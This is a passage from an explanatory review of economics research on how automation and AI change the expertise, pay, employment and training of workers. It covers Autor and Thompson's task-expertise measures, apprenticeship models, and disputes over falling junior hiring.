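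The measure may also count new technology as expertise, mainly in tasks that occupations added after 1977. An online merchant's task of deciding where to place product listings to attract "online traffic" scores 4.9, the same as an acupuncturist's task of applying moxibustion, a treatment with burning herbs. Creating web-based tools for bioinformatics scores only 0.3. The merchant's task probably scores so high because "online" was still a rare word in the school texts behind the guide.

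Autor and Thompson measure changes in expertise using the same matching of 1977 and 2018 task descriptions that showed which tasks had left American jobs. Suppose an occupation had four tasks in 1977, with scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2, averaging 0.5. Removing the task at −1 raises the average to 1, while removing the task at 2 lowers it to 0. They calculate the effect of added tasks in the same way, within the 2018 list, so that a task that was only reworded doesn't count as a change in expertise.

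### Results for 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then compared these changes with changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018. The table gives their main estimates for occupations within the same broad group, holding the other kind of change constant.

| Change in the occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5.1% |
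| Number of tasks rises by 10 per cent | +3.3% | +14% |

One standard deviation more expertise is associated with about 18 per cent higher pay. Having more tasks in an occupation is associated with both higher pay and higher employment, as would happen if demand for the occupation's work had grown. More expertise raises pay but lowers employment, as would happen if fewer people were able to do the work. Earlier task models predict only the effects of the number of tasks.

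The pay result holds separately for removed and added tasks. Occupations that lost expert tasks or gained easy ones fell behind in pay, and occupations that lost easy tasks or gained expert ones moved ahead. For employment, the estimate is clear only for removed tasks. The evidence on removed tasks bears most directly on the model, because automation removes tasks, and it is least affected by the scoring of new words.

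These patterns are reliable, but they explain little of what happened to American jobs. Changes in expertise alone account for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and 2.3 per cent of the variation in employment growth. The changes were also small. Average expertise rose by 0.008 standard deviations a decade across all workers and by 0.032 in clerical and administrative work, where it rose most. Rising expertise could explain the whole fall in the number of bookkeeping clerks only if it had risen by about 0.2 standard deviations a decade in that occupation, six times the clerical average. Either expertise rose far more in bookkeeping than in other clerical work, or something else also reduced the number of clerks.

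The pay estimates also don't distinguish between an occupation's average pay rising because the same people earn more and rising because its lowest-paid workers leave. Autor and Thompson found signs of both, but their data were not precise enough to separate them with confidence.

### The test with routine tasks

Occupations gain and lose tasks for many reasons, including trade and reorganisation, and some of these could affect pay directly. Autor and Thompson therefore predicted each occupation's change in expertise using only its tasks in 1977, by calculating what its average expertise would be if all its routine tasks disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

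Suppose two occupations each have two routine tasks and two others. In the first, the routine tasks have expertise scores of 0 and 0.4 and the others 1 and 1.4, so removing the routine tasks raises the average from 0.7 to 1.2. In the second, the scores are reversed, and removing the routine tasks lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.2. This difference could explain why pay in routine occupations did not consistently fall as their employment shrank, which had puzzled economists for years.

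The model predicts pay well but not employment. Relative pay fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it, by similar amounts for the same size of predicted change. The table gives the estimated effect, in log points per decade, of a predicted one-standard-deviation rise in expertise.

| | All 300 occupations | Without four that nearly disappeared | Implied by the realised change in expertise |
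|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +5.3 | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| Employment | −1.6 | −16.3 | −2.0 |

With every occupation included, the effect on employment is −0.016 in Autor and Thompson's units, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It becomes −0.163 only when they leave out telephone operators and the three other occupations whose near-disappearance contradicts the model. They chose these four because employment in them had collapsed, but employment is what the test is meant to explain. The stronger result therefore describes occupations that survived automation, and someone forecasting the effects of AI can't know in advance which those will be.

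Expertise also changed much less than predicted, as the last column of the table shows. A predicted rise of one standard deviation corresponded to an actual rise of only about 0.05, or 0.04 after allowing for broad occupational groups and the number of routine tasks. One reason is that routine tasks didn't all disappear, and still made up 32 per cent of tasks in 2018. If a change this small had the effects that Autor and Thompson estimated across all 303 occupations, pay would have risen by 0.7 log points instead of 5.3, and employment would have fallen by about 2.

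The gap has two possible explanations, which the test can't distinguish. The word scores may be so noisy that the comparison of 303 occupations understates the true effect of expertise. Or the predictions may capture something else about these occupations. For example, jobs in which the nonroutine work was the expert part may have gained from a growing demand for judgement, unrelated to who could enter them.

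It also leaves out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, who had the highest possible exposure to automation on this measure. All of their 1977 tasks count as routine, so no tasks would remain to score.

### Average expertise and the hardest task

In the expertise model, the barrier to entering an occupation is its hardest task, but Autor and Thompson measure the average expertise of all its tasks, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The difference matters because the average and the expertise required for the hardest task can change differently when machines take over the easier work.

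Even if the model were exactly right, the average expertise of the tasks left to people would be an unreliable guide to pay. In the occupation whose hardest task is at 0.8, this average rises from 0.29 to 0.34 as the automation threshold goes from 0 to 0.3, then falls to 0.28 as the threshold reaches 0.6, with generic tasks scored as 0. The hardest task stays at 0.8 throughout, and pay keeps rising. In the occupation whose hardest task is at 0.4, average expertise falls from 0.06 to 0.04 as the threshold reaches 0.3, but pay more than doubles compared with an economy without machines. Pay drops only when the last expert task is automated.

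The model's prediction differs most from the data for bookkeeping clerks. In the model, removing the easy tasks from a job doesn't reduce the number of people who can do its hardest one, so employment in the occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened to everyone. Removing easy tasks therefore can't explain the loss of half a million clerks unless the occupation also gained tasks harder than any it had before, a change the formal model leaves out.

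The evidence may fit a soft barrier better than the hard one in the model. If less expert people can do difficult tasks, only more slowly, then employers would gradually prefer people with more training as difficult tasks make up more of a job. Average expertise would then matter in its own right. On this reading, Autor and Thompson's results support the claim that it matters which tasks machines take over, but they are much weaker evidence that a worker who can't do the hardest task produces nothing.

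### Did employers simply need fewer clerks?

Software may instead have let fewer clerks do all the bookkeeping that customers wanted. Autor and Thompson accept this explanation, saturated demand, as plausible, although their model rules it out.

Saturated demand explains the fall in the number of clerks more easily than the expertise model does, but it doesn't by itself explain why pay rose, because employers who need fewer clerks have no reason to pay each of them more. The explanation also has to assume that firms keep their more capable staff. Suppose a firm has five clerks who earn $11 an hour and five who earn $15, for an average of $13. When the lower-paid five leave, the average rises to $15 although nobody has had a raise. The firm wouldn't have to dismiss anyone. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson suggests that employers can manage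 this kind of change by not replacing people who leave.

The inventory clerks are harder to explain in this way. Their productivity also rose, but their number nearly tripled while their pay fell. Growing demand for their work could have raised their number, but it should have raised their pay too. Easier entry explains both changes.

The wider data give some support to saturated demand, since occupations that lost tasks shrank, as one would expect if machines made workers more productive but buyers wanted little more of what they produced. But in the routine-task test, the share of tasks an occupation stood to lose has no detectable effect on employment once Autor and Thompson account for expertise. They conclude that rising expertise requirements reduced employment in routine occupations more than the loss of tasks did, although this relies on the sample that excludes the four collapsed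 occupations.

Counting tasks is also a crude way to measure how much work machines have taken over. A clerk may have spent half her day copying figures into a ledger and ten minutes on a disputed invoice, but each counts as one task. If easy tasks usually took up more of the day, automating them raised productivity most, and the measured effect of expertise would include part of the effect of saturated demand. Data on the price and volume of bookkeeping services would help separate the two explanations, but the official task lists contain neither.

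### How much does new work pay?

Occupations also gain tasks, and Autor and Thompson found that relative pay rose in those that gained expert ones. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, study the addition of tasks directly. They count a job as new work if its title entered the Census Bureau's official list of occupations after a certain date. "Artificial intelligence specialist", for example, joined the list in 2000. They match these titles to workers' descriptions of their jobs in a large government survey.

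Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3 per cent of American workers had a job whose title had appeared since 1970. Earlier researchers had to infer this figure from the share of new titles in each occupation, which gives about a third. That method overstates new work partly because it assumes that a new title immediately attracts as many workers as an old one.

People in new work earn 15.6 log points more than others, mostly because new job titles are common in well-paid occupations. Within the same detailed occupation, the premium is 2.7 log points. It falls to 1.8 between workers who also have similar education, age and other characteristics and work in the same industry and county. The premium is 3.8 log points for titles linked to new technology, such as database administrator, and 1.0 for others, such as conference planner.

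If the premium for new job titles reflects scarce expertise, it should shrink as more people learn the work. Pay differences by age of title fit this prediction. Workers in titles from 2000–2018 earn 4.7 log points more than comparable workers in titles that existed by 1970. The premium is 1.6 log points for titles from 1980–2000 and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. But all these figures describe pay in 2011–2023, so they can't show whether the older titles ever paid more. The newest kinds of work may be inherently better paid.

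People who move into new work may also be more able, and so would have earned more anywhere. Autor and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. In linked census records from 1940 and 1950, people who had done new work earned more later, even after allowing for whether they were still doing it. This suggests that they had learned something valuable, although it could mean that they were more able to begin with.

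New work does at least respond to demand. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* compares counties where the American government built large factories during the Second World War with similar counties. The share of workers in new work did not differ between the two groups in 1940, but in 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories, compared with a national share of about 7 per cent.

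The premium for new work does little for workers whose expertise has lost its value. Even for technology-linked titles, it is a fraction of the 13 per cent that inventory clerks lost in real pay. Workers under 30 and those with degrees are the most likely to do new work, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. For people with less than four years of college, new work has moved from factories and offices towards health and personal services, which usually pay less. A premium for scarce new skills would also arise if each skill were separate from the others, so it supports the link between scarcity and pay without showing that expertise is hierarchical.

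### Early evidence from AI

Most measures of exposure to AI are of little use for testing the expertise model. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that well-paid jobs are more exposed across these measures, but that the measures don't show whether AI will erode or increase the expertise those jobs need. A test has to distinguish the expert tasks in each job from the easy ones.

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries, posted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that advertisements fell by 6.1 per cent on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks, as it did for human resources specialists, whose paperwork AI now handles. Pay fell where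 AI could do the more specialised tasks, as it did for junior software engineers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes the pay gain over two and a half years as slight.

The result matches the expertise model's prediction for pay, and it comes from a different technology and many more countries than the original test. But advertised pay is only what firms offer new staff, so it rises if a firm stops hiring juniors and advertises only for experienced people, even if no one's pay has changed. The fall in advertisements may also have had causes beyond what AI could already do. It was larger in countries with strict employment protection, and Klein Teeselink and Carey suggest that firms there were reluctant to hire people they might later be unable to dismiss.

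The consultancy PwC applied their method to job advertisements worldwide in its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*. It classes about half of advertised jobs as "democratised", meaning that AI reduces the expertise they need, and around a quarter as "professionalised", meaning that AI raises it. Medical secretaries and IT systems administrators are among the democratised jobs. Risk & Insurance's *AI Is Reshaping U.S. Jobs and Skills, Creating a Two-Track Labor Market* summarises the findings as democratised jobs falling behind. Lower pay in those jobs would fit the model, but fewer openings would not, because the model predicts that easier entry increases employment.

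*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses American data on pay and employment by occupation and industry to compare jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure to AI with jobs at the 10th. Pay was 4.9 per cent lower in the more exposed jobs, with no detectable change in employment. In separate data on job advertisements and careers, advertised pay was 8.7 per cent lower and starting pay 10.8 per cent lower.

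Falling pay with unchanged employment may still be consistent with a model in which the two move in opposite directions. Azar and colleagues rank jobs by total exposure, so their estimate combines jobs that lost expert tasks with jobs that lost easy ones. It could also combine a fall in demand, which would reduce employment, with easier entry, which would increase it. A simpler explanation, which requires no change in expertise, is that workers in exposed jobs accept lower pay because they have fewer offers elsewhere. Azar and colleagues also find that these workers move between employers less often.

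*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) comes closer to what the model describes. It uses language models' ratings of occupational tasks, rather than counts of rare words, to measure how AI lowers the expertise needed to enter an occupation. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, pay depends on what they call a race between productivity and scarcity. AI raises pay by making each worker more productive, but lowers it by letting more people do the job. Autor and Thompson's model contains the same two forces, but there scarcity disappears all at once when machines take over the last expert task. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, pay can rise even when an occupation loses some of its scarcity.

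Freund and Mann, whose model has no hierarchy of expertise, project that moderate exposure to AI will benefit workers on average and that high exposure will harm them. They expect pay for social skills to rise, pay for analytical skills to fall, and low earners to gain more than high earners. They also find that the effects differ widely within an occupation, so its average pay could stay level while some of its workers gain and others lose. A comparison of 303 occupational averages would not show those gains and losses.

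## What happens to beginners when simple tasks are automated

In Autor and Thompson's model, each worker has a fixed level of expertise, so nobody in the accountancy practice learns to do a harder task. Real experts start as beginners. Eva, who structures the mergers, probably entered receipts in her first year, prepared accounts for several more and sat in on a few deals before she ran one. If software did the simple work, the practice could serve its clients without a beginner, but it would have nobody learning to replace Eva.

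People learn hard tasks partly by doing easy ones beside someone more skilled. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, calls what they learn this way tacit knowledge, meaning skills that nobody can fully put into words. In investment banking, filling in a financial model follows standard procedures, but choosing the right model and noticing an odd figure take tacit knowledge. The formal models focus more on how beginners pay for their training and whom they learn from than on the practice they lose.

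### How beginners pay for training

A firm that teaches general skills can lose its trainee to a rival that paid nothing for the training. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem, and Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* how professional firms avoid it. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. She accepts less pay than her work brings in because she is learning, so the firm recovers the cost of training her before she can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, her work brings in little to cover that cost.

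In *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017), Garicano and Rayo worked out the most profitable form of this bargain for the firm, using a model without AI. The firm trains the beginner for free until she can produce 1/e, or about 37%, of what a fully trained worker produces. She then works in exchange for the remaining knowledge, which the firm hands over gradually so that she stays.

A simple version of the model shows where e comes from. The trainee has no savings, works unpaid (a stand-in for low pay) and can leave at any time with whatever she has learned. She stays only if each year's lessons add as much to the value of her future work as she gives up in pay. At a discount rate of r, output of x a year for life is worth x/r today, so her output has to grow at the rate r. If she starts at x₀ and finishes at H, the apprenticeship lasts ln(H/x₀)/r years, and her work is worth this much to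 the firm today:

x₀ × ln(H/x₀) / r

Teaching a beginner less at the start makes the apprenticeship longer but lowers the value of her work in each year of it. The firm does best at x₀ = H/e, when the apprenticeship lasts 1/r years, or ten years at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

Now suppose that AI can produce an amount *a* by itself. A beginner who can't outperform it earns the firm nothing, so the firm has to bring her up to *a* for free. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, call H/a the expertise leverage ratio. If this ratio is above e, the firm would have given her that much free training anyway, and the apprenticeship is at least as profitable as before AI. If the ratio is below e, the firm has less knowledge left to sell and the apprenticeship gets shorter.

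The table applies the simple version to a worker who produces $200,000 a year when fully trained, using a discount rate of 10 per cent.

| AI's output alone | Trained worker's output | Ratio | Length of apprenticeship | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $200,000 | – | 10 years | $736,000 |
| $60,000 | $200,000 | 3.3 | 10 years | $736,000 |
| $120,000 | $200,000 | 1.7 | 5.1 years | $613,000 |
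| $180,000 | $200,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 years | $190,000 |
| $180,000 | $400,000 | 2.2 | 8.0 years | $1,437,000 |

Training stops being profitable when its value to the firm falls below the cost of recruiting and supervising the trainee. If that cost were $300,000, the firm would stop hiring beginners once AI could produce $180,000 alone, unless AI also made trained workers much more productive. If a trained worker produced $400,000 with AI, the ratio of that output to AI's output alone would still be below e, yet the apprenticeship would be worth almost twice as much to the firm as before AI. A ratio above e guarantees that training is profitable, but training can also be profitable below e. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor, which AI raises by doing the menial work, and the ceiling, which it raises by helping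 experts.

The simple version also overstates the trainee's value. Once she outperforms the AI, it counts all of her output, but a firm that could get $120,000 of work from the AI for almost nothing would value her mainly for what she produces beyond that.

### Learning from weaker teachers

In Ide's model, automation can damage training even if every beginner still finds a job. Each expert runs a project with N tasks, of which machines do I, and hires N − I novices for the rest. A novice learns exactly her expert's level of skill and becomes an expert in the next generation. The best experts train several novices each, while the least skilled experts can't afford any, so average skill rises over time. In the long run, output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

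(N − I)^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger if exceptionally skilled experts are more common. A rise in the threshold I reduces the number of novices per expert and slows growth.

Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. Each active expert trains 1.7 novices, 59 per cent of experts train novices, and output grows by 30 per cent a generation. If I rises to 1.5, each active expert trains only 1.2 novices. The novices whom the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts, so 83 per cent of experts train novices and growth falls to about 10 per cent a generation.

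Output at first rises by 68 per cent, because machines in the example are twice as productive as novices and more experts are at work. The gain shrinks to 41 per cent after one generation and 19 per cent after two, and it disappears after three. After four, output is 16 per cent lower than it would have been without the extra automation. Statistics on entry-level employment would not reveal the problem at any point, because all the novices have work.

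Novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts, but they have no savings. They can't borrow either, since a lender can neither check tacit knowledge nor repossess it. They can offer only their labour, and wages can't fall below zero. When the best experts decide whether to use a machine, they therefore ignore part of the future income their trainees would have earned. Ide proves that automation reduces welfare, the discounted income of all generations, if people give enough weight to the future. With the values in his example, the loss is about 17 per cent before counting the cost of the extra machines.

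The result depends on each expert running a fixed number of projects. If automation also saves supervision time, the best experts can take on more projects and may train more novices, which would raise growth. New tasks for novices would also raise growth. Ide considers the early evidence on AI more consistent with displacement, but he has only anecdotal reports that graduates are moving to smaller firms. He has better evidence that good teachers matter, citing a study of a large company in which younger engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues.

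### Tutors, simulators and harder first jobs

AI can make training cheaper for firms, because a trainee can ask a chatbot to explain a contract clause as often as she likes without using a partner's time. But chatbots are best at teaching what people have already written down, which excludes tacit knowledge. Trainees may also learn less if AI does their work for them. Ide cites a 2026 model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI agents replace people's own effort to learn and so erode the stock of public knowledge. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineers, suggests that universities should make courses compulsory if AI can't achieve the learning objectives for the student.

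Simulated practice has a precedent in nuclear power. American regulators require licensed reactor operators to train periodically in simulators, because running a largely automated plant rarely gives them practice handling emergencies. So people can practise a skill they don't use in daily work. But these operators are already qualified, and the law requires the industry to keep them in practice. A law firm has no such obligation to graduates it hasn't hired, so simulators would give them the practice that contract review used to provide, but not the income.

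Several proposals address the cost of training beginners. Garicano points to Singapore, where a government scheme refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training, and suggests that competing firms could share training costs. Rayo mentions public grants, loans, and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for an extended period after their training, but considers all of these costly. He prefers to have universities teach general principles, so that graduates start above the level of the AI and do harder work from their first day.

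### How German managers would fill the gap

Harder first jobs will help beginners only if firms want beginners for them. Rost and Stephany (2026) tested this in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* with a survey experiment on managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. They sent questionnaires to chief executives in summer 2026 and asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work that beginners typically do. For 730 managers, chosen at random, the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries. For the other 705, it required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

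The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.21 for standardised work, slightly in favour of AI, and 0.54 points lower for complex work, slightly against it. Managers also rated human checks on AI's output as 0.15 points more important for complex work. This effect was smaller partly because the average for standardised work was already 4.32.

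So among beginners' tasks, managers would give AI the simple ones first, as hierarchical automation assumes. But the complex version also described work that is harder to specify and check, so the result fits Catalini, Hui and Wu's account of verification equally well.

Before the managers read either scenario, Rost and Stephany asked them how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect. Of the rest, far more expected hiring to fall than to rise, especially for beginners.

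| Expected effect of AI on the firm's hiring | Beginners | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany predicted that managers would expect to hire more experienced people, but found that they expected to hire fewer. Managers still expected a shift towards experience because they expected to cut hiring of beginners even more.

These are intentions and forecasts. The managers considered a hypothetical need, without wages, applicants or the cost of installing the software, and the forecasts give the number of firms that expect a change, not the number of jobs affected. Actual job advertisements suggest that harder first jobs may come with fewer openings. Rost and Stephany cite a 2026 study by Westby and colleagues, who found that junior software vacancies declined relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared, while employers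 asked for more experience and problem-solving in the remaining junior roles, which leaves beginners' earlier training to someone else.

### The dispute over young workers' jobs

The most widely discussed evidence on actual employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared workers of different ages. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19 per cent below what it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones, compared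 with 15 per cent below in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6 per cent. The change came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with no sign of more departures. Pay did not adjust. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks.

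Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not estimates of AI's effect. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms, and it shrinks when they control for occupations' education requirements. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pandemic had disrupted the earlier trend and that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was new.

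*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Its data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. When exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are analysed separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they are analysed together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

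Their explanation resembles the apprenticeship models. Remote work makes supervising a beginner take more of a senior's time and slows the beginner's learning, so hiring beginners becomes a worse investment. If this explanation is right, the fall in junior hiring confirms that firms hire beginners partly for the skills they will develop, but AI isn't the main cause of the fall.

The two measures are hard to separate because they move so closely together, and the estimates rest on the minority of jobs that rank high on one and low on the other. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter Cappelli shares the worry about juniors in empty offices but was not convinced by Lambert and Schindler's study, because it measures remote work and AI only indirectly. They partly answer this by also using job advertisements that explicitly offered remote work in 2021 and 2022, and find similar results. Brynjolfsson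 and colleagues find that their gap persists when they control for remote work. The two studies also track different outcomes, the number of young people employed until mid-2026 in one and the junior share of new hires until 2025 in the other.

Recession is the other main possible explanation for the fall in young workers' employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared recent American data with the periods around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, using the same ranking of industries. Young workers' employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16 per cent relative to other industries and older workers. Around the two earlier recessions, the relative fall was between 15 and 18 per cent. The main difference is that older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, while this time their employment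 seems to have held up.

Germany's weak economy also makes it hard to tell how much AI is affecting beginners' jobs. Rost and Stephany report that Arntz and colleagues (2026) found a negative but statistically insignificant link between AI exposure and employment among Germans aged 20 to 29, after allowing for remote work and the recession, which they regard as the main cause. In the managers' survey, 42 per cent of firms with falling revenue expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5 per cent of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Struggling firms may be using AI to save money, or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

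Other studies find no clear effect specific to beginners. Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American college graduates. Using data from 110 economies, Ando and colleagues found that job advertisements fell for exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

Some studies compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, which avoids the overlap between AI exposure and remote work, but their results conflict too. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger's estimate that junior employment at American firms that adopted AI fell by 9 per cent relative to other firms, with no change for seniors. Meng and Chen report that Humlum and Vestergaard found no such decline in Denmark. Adopters may also differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. Young Americans probably have less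 access to exposed jobs than before, but the studies don't establish how much of that is due to AI.

### How AI can help beginners and reduce their jobs

AI has often helped beginners most in experiments. Rost and Stephany cite *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found some of the largest productivity gains among less experienced workers. With such gains, the number of jobs for beginners can rise or fall, depending on which tasks the tool lets them do.

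Suppose a support centre receives 1,200 simple and 1,200 difficult queries a day. Sixty beginners, who cost $120 a day, answer 20 simple queries each. Thirty experienced workers, who cost $240 a day, answer 40 difficult ones each. An AI assistant then lets a beginner answer 30 simple queries a day but doesn't help the experienced workers. If beginners still can't handle difficult queries, the centre needs only 40 beginners. If the assistant also lets them answer difficult queries at the same speed, each answer costs $4 from a beginner and $6 from an experienced worker, and the centre could employ 80 beginners and no experienced workers.

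An experiment on simple queries would find the same 50 per cent gain in both cases. It couldn't measure the effect on hiring, because everyone in it would already have the job. Hiring also depends on how many queries customers send. If quicker answers led them to send more than 1,800 simple queries a day, the centre would need more than its original 60 beginners, even if beginners could answer only simple queries.

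The third possibility is that the AI answers the simple queries itself, so the centre needs no beginners for them. The payroll data fit Ide and Talamàs's distinction between AI that assists and AI that acts alone, since young workers' employment fell where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in public data, but the estimate was imprecise and sensitive to earlier trends.

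An AI assistant that raises a beginner's output makes her apprenticeship easier to finance, because her work is worth more to the firm that trains her. An AI that does her work alone raises the skill level she must reach before her work is worth anything to the firm. Higher output with an assistant doesn't prove that she has learned more. To measure learning, researchers would have to test her without the assistant or follow her for long enough to see whether she can handle difficult queries.
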